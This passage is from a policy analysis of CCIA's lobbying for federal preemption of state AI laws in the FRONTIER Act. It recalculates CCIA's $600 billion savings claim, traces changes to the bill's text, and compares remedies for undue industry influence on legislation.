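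At the December panel, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the real question was whether the country had a harmonized approach. In estimates published in 2025, CCIA claimed that removing state laws would produce savings whether or not Congress replaced them with federal ones. The two positions are compatible, since an association can prefer one national rule and still think that having no rule is better than having fifty state rules.

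Another panelist suggested a way to find out what CCIA wants most. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, wanted Congress to match the strongest protections that states had adopted. That would give companies a strict and nearly uniform standard. If CCIA supported such a bill, that would be good evidence that its main concern is uniformity. Opposition would suggest that it also wants lighter rules, though it might object specifically to one of the state laws that Congress copied.

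### Checking the $600 billion

CCIA claims that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 to 2035. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, shows how he calculated this in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). About $39 billion would come from cheaper contractors and $561 billion from higher tax receipts.

The tax figure starts from a Penn Wharton forecast that AI will raise US GDP by 1.5% by 2035. Wagener phases this gain in over ten years, which adds $3,244 billion to GDP in total, and assumes that the government collects 17.3% of it in tax:

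$3,244 billion × 0.173 = $561 billion

The multiplication is correct, but he credits preemption with the entire $3,244 billion gain he expects from AI. This would be right only if AI added nothing to GDP for ten years while state laws remained in force. CCIA's own research found that American workers using AI were already 15% more productive on average in 2025, when states enacted 131 AI laws by its count.

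For the contractor savings, Wagener assumes only that preemption would increase AI adoption by 20%. We can apply the same assumption to the tax figure if the economic gain rises in proportion to adoption. If GDP grows by 1.5% with preemption, it would grow by 1.5% / 1.2 = 1.25% without it, so preemption accounts for a sixth of the extra tax, or about $94 billion. If the 1.5% is instead what AI would add with state laws in place, preemption would add another fifth to the extra tax, or about $112 billion. With the $39 billion from contractors, the total is roughly $130 billion to $150 billion, at most about a quarter of the published figure.

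Wagener assumes the 20% and cites no measurement of it. If the figure were 5%, the total would fall to about $37 billion, and at 1% to less than $8 billion. The $39 billion also depends on a generous reading of "20%". He multiplies the 15% productivity gain by 20% to get 3%, which is right if a fifth of all contractors' staff start using AI because of preemption. If use instead rises by a fifth, for example from 40% of staff to 48%, the gain is 1.2% and the saving is about $16 billion.

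Six months earlier, Wagener had estimated savings of up to $269 billion in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025). The total more than doubled because he changed how he projected AI's effect on GDP. Neither estimate measures how much state laws slow AI adoption, and calculating the savings from removing those laws requires that figure.

The estimate also concerns a different provision, a broad override of state AI laws that Congress was considering adding to a defence bill in November 2025. Wagener's examples include a consulting firm whose California and Texas offices cannot use the same AI tool. Section 9(b) would still let states regulate how such a firm uses AI, so the savings from that clause would be much smaller still. CCIA suggested that its $600 billion could pay for a $2,500 cheque to every adult citizen. An aide who used the figure to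 offset spending in H.R. 9925 would be promising money that the government is very unlikely to receive.

The complaint can be true even though the estimate is bad. Following many different sets of rules does cost more than following one, and companies are well placed to notice when two rules conflict. At the panel, Schruers gave a real example of laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. However, Section 9 lets states keep their age-verification rules, so the bill would not solve that problem.

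Other evidence about costs has the same mismatch. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, reports that 65% of small businesses worry about the cost of conflicting state and local AI laws. Most small businesses use AI rather than develop it, so Section 9(b) would do little for them. On the other side, *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, an article on the New York State Senate's website, calls the cost of regulation trivial for trillion-dollar companies. That is probably true of their compliance costs, but it leaves out the cost of delays, and many developers are far smaller.

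### Motives and other supporters

CCIA is a trade association and exists to serve its members, so it probably would not have joined the debate without a commercial motive. For an association, it is better to ask whether people with no stake in its members' profits reach the same conclusion.

Federal preemption of state AI laws also has some support outside AI firms. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the bill, argued that a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" would make the country fall behind China, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asks for temporary preemption, which fits the free-market campaign group's general dislike of regulation. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government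 should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep control of issues such as children's safety and fraud. Section 9 divides the work roughly this way, although it would also block the core of a frontier safety bill he proposed in Utah.

Since people can favour a national rule for such different reasons, the match between CCIA's position and its members' profits is weak evidence that the position is wrong, but it is a reason to check CCIA's numbers.

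### Who changed the text

CCIA did not originate the idea of federal preemption, since a proposal to override state AI laws was already before Congress when CCIA published its first estimate in May 2025. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, but President Trump backed preemption in a December executive order, and the White House asked Congress for a national standard in March 2026. Any sponsor who wanted Republican votes had reason to include preemption even without hearing from CCIA.

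The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, and several public interest groups objected to the June draft. In a letter described in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the technology industry would use the clause to challenge state laws in court. The July bill covered fewer subjects, as critics wanted, but also dropped the three-year limit, a change that suits developers. In *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, Americans for Responsible Innovation credits the sponsors with answering some of the critics' concerns but complains that the new bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

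The June draft included whistleblower protections, but later versions of the safety bill did not. Comparing the texts doesn't show who wanted the protections removed. Developers could have had them removed, or the sponsors, who were splitting a huge draft into separate bills, may have left them for another bill.

Similar wording can also mislead someone who doesn't check the dates. Anthropic's leaked draft would have displaced state rules on the same three subjects as Section 9, and it set the same catastrophe thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. These similarities don't show that Anthropic wrote the House bill, because the House text dates from July and Politico revealed Anthropic's draft in October. Anthropic may well have borrowed from the House, or both may have borrowed from California.

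The November change went against what CCIA had been asking for. The midterm results are the most obvious explanation, because Trahan no longer needed a Republican partner to move a bill through the next House. Critics had been pressing for the change since June, when Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in her home state. The critics may have persuaded her before the election, and the result may only have freed her to act.

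The next table gives rough probabilities for the main claims about CCIA. These are judgments rather than calculations, but they make it easier to see which claims the evidence supports and what could change them.

| Claim | Probability | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| CCIA prefers one national standard to separate state laws | 95% | A CCIA endorsement of a strong state law |
| Section 9(b), as introduced in July, would save large developers money | 85% | Signs that the new federal duties would cost more than the state ones they replaced |
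| CCIA would oppose floor preemption | 75% | A statement accepting a federal floor |
| Congress would have left out Section 9(b) without CCIA's work | 5% | Emails, earlier drafts or a sponsor's account |
| Preemption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035 | Under 1% | A measurement showing that state laws prevent nearly all AI adoption |

CCIA's preference is clear, its estimate is badly wrong, and it probably had little influence on the clause. A single grade for honesty or influence would leave out most of this.

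### Lobbying and expertise

Critics of the AI industry often treat its policy work as only lobbying, while companies say officials cannot write workable rules without them. The FRONTIER Act shows why officials might need help. It would give a new under secretary of commerce 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, rules for licensing outside evaluators, and criteria for when a modified model needs a new risk assessment. Few people outside the largest developers have ever had to decide whether changes to a real frontier model call for a new assessment.

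The critics are right that a company chooses which facts to offer. A developer might explain to an official in detail why a proposed test takes four months, and never mention a cheaper two-week test that its model fails. The official can be misled even if every statement is accurate. This is the risk in the technical arguments that companies prefer, according to the former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed.

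Schruers's comments on audits show that advice can be useful and also convenient for developers. He said lawmakers should first define what an AI audit would measure and which standards it would apply, and he suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. An audit without a standard can easily become a formality. But if a legislature waited for standards bodies to finish, developers would have several more years without mandatory audits. A legislator could accept his point and still set a date by which audits must begin.

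Companies have much less authority on how much risk is acceptable than on how their models behave. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An engineer who built the model may know better than anyone how often it helps with dangerous requests, but has no better claim than anyone else to decide how many deaths would outweigh faster drug discovery. Officials should therefore ask developers for facts, but not let them set the standard for acceptable risk.

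The need for expertise also doesn't justify private influence. A company can put its technical objections in writing, where rivals, academics and evaluators such as METR can correct them. CCIA deserves some credit here, because Wagener published enough of his method for readers to find the problem with simple arithmetic. The $600 billion figure would have been much harder to check if a lobbyist had mentioned it in a private conversation.

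Seeing everything companies say as lobbying explains which facts they offer, but it is a poor guide to whether those facts are true. Officials who dismissed companies' input for that reason would lose information they need. But if they had relied on companies' expertise without checking it, they would have accepted the $600 billion figure.

### Which remedies would help

Wei and colleagues proposed several ways to reduce undue industry influence. Each would improve only some of the eight steps.

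| Remedy | Steps it would improve most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Technical expertise inside government | Pricing the clause; judging the technical claim | Companies can hire the experts away |
| Independent funding for researchers and public interest groups | Judging the technical claim; finding people without the commercial motive | Funders have aims of their own |
| Disclosure of companies' policy work | Collecting positions; finding contradictions; tracing the text | People can still talk without leaving a record |
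| Better access for civil society groups | Judging the technical claim; finding out who else wanted a change | It doesn't reveal what companies asked for |

Disclosure would probably help the most for the effort involved. The least certain answers about the FRONTIER Act came from the steps that depended on private requests, which lobbying reports don't record. If companies had to file any legislative text they gave to a congressional office, a researcher could compare it with the next draft in an afternoon. The rule should also apply to unions and advocacy groups, since a record of only the companies' requests would make companies look responsible for every change.

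Government expertise would help most with claims about AI systems themselves. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for three years for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. Its staff could tell a committee whether a test really takes four months. They might not have caught the error in CCIA's estimate, because finding it required a budget analyst rather than an AI researcher.

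Independent funding would make researchers less dependent on the companies they check, but it would not make them neutral. Public First Action got half its money from Anthropic, and a foundation worried about catastrophic risk will tend to fund people who share that worry. A researcher should check these groups' claims using the same steps as for a firm's claims.

Experts need evidence to examine as well as funding. The July bill would require large developers to publish redacted reports of their yearly compliance audits, but it would exempt the deeper assessments of the very largest developers from freedom of information requests. Some of this material could help someone steal a model or build a weapon, which is a good reason to keep it secret. But that secrecy would leave journalists and outside researchers far less able than officials and evaluators to check a developer's technical claims.

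Civil society groups were heard on the June draft. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, quoted by Capitol Releases, said the July bill incorporated much of the feedback from various stakeholders. The institute still wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready, a sensible request that H.R. 9925 did not meet. Better access might have helped the institute make its case. A public record of such requests would also show when a change had support beyond industry.

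None of the four remedies reveals much about what a company would have done without a commercial motive. Internal messages can help, as California's lawsuit against OpenAI may show, but courts rarely obtain them while a bill is still before Congress. An aide advising on a vote will usually have to judge the clause itself without knowing the company's motive.
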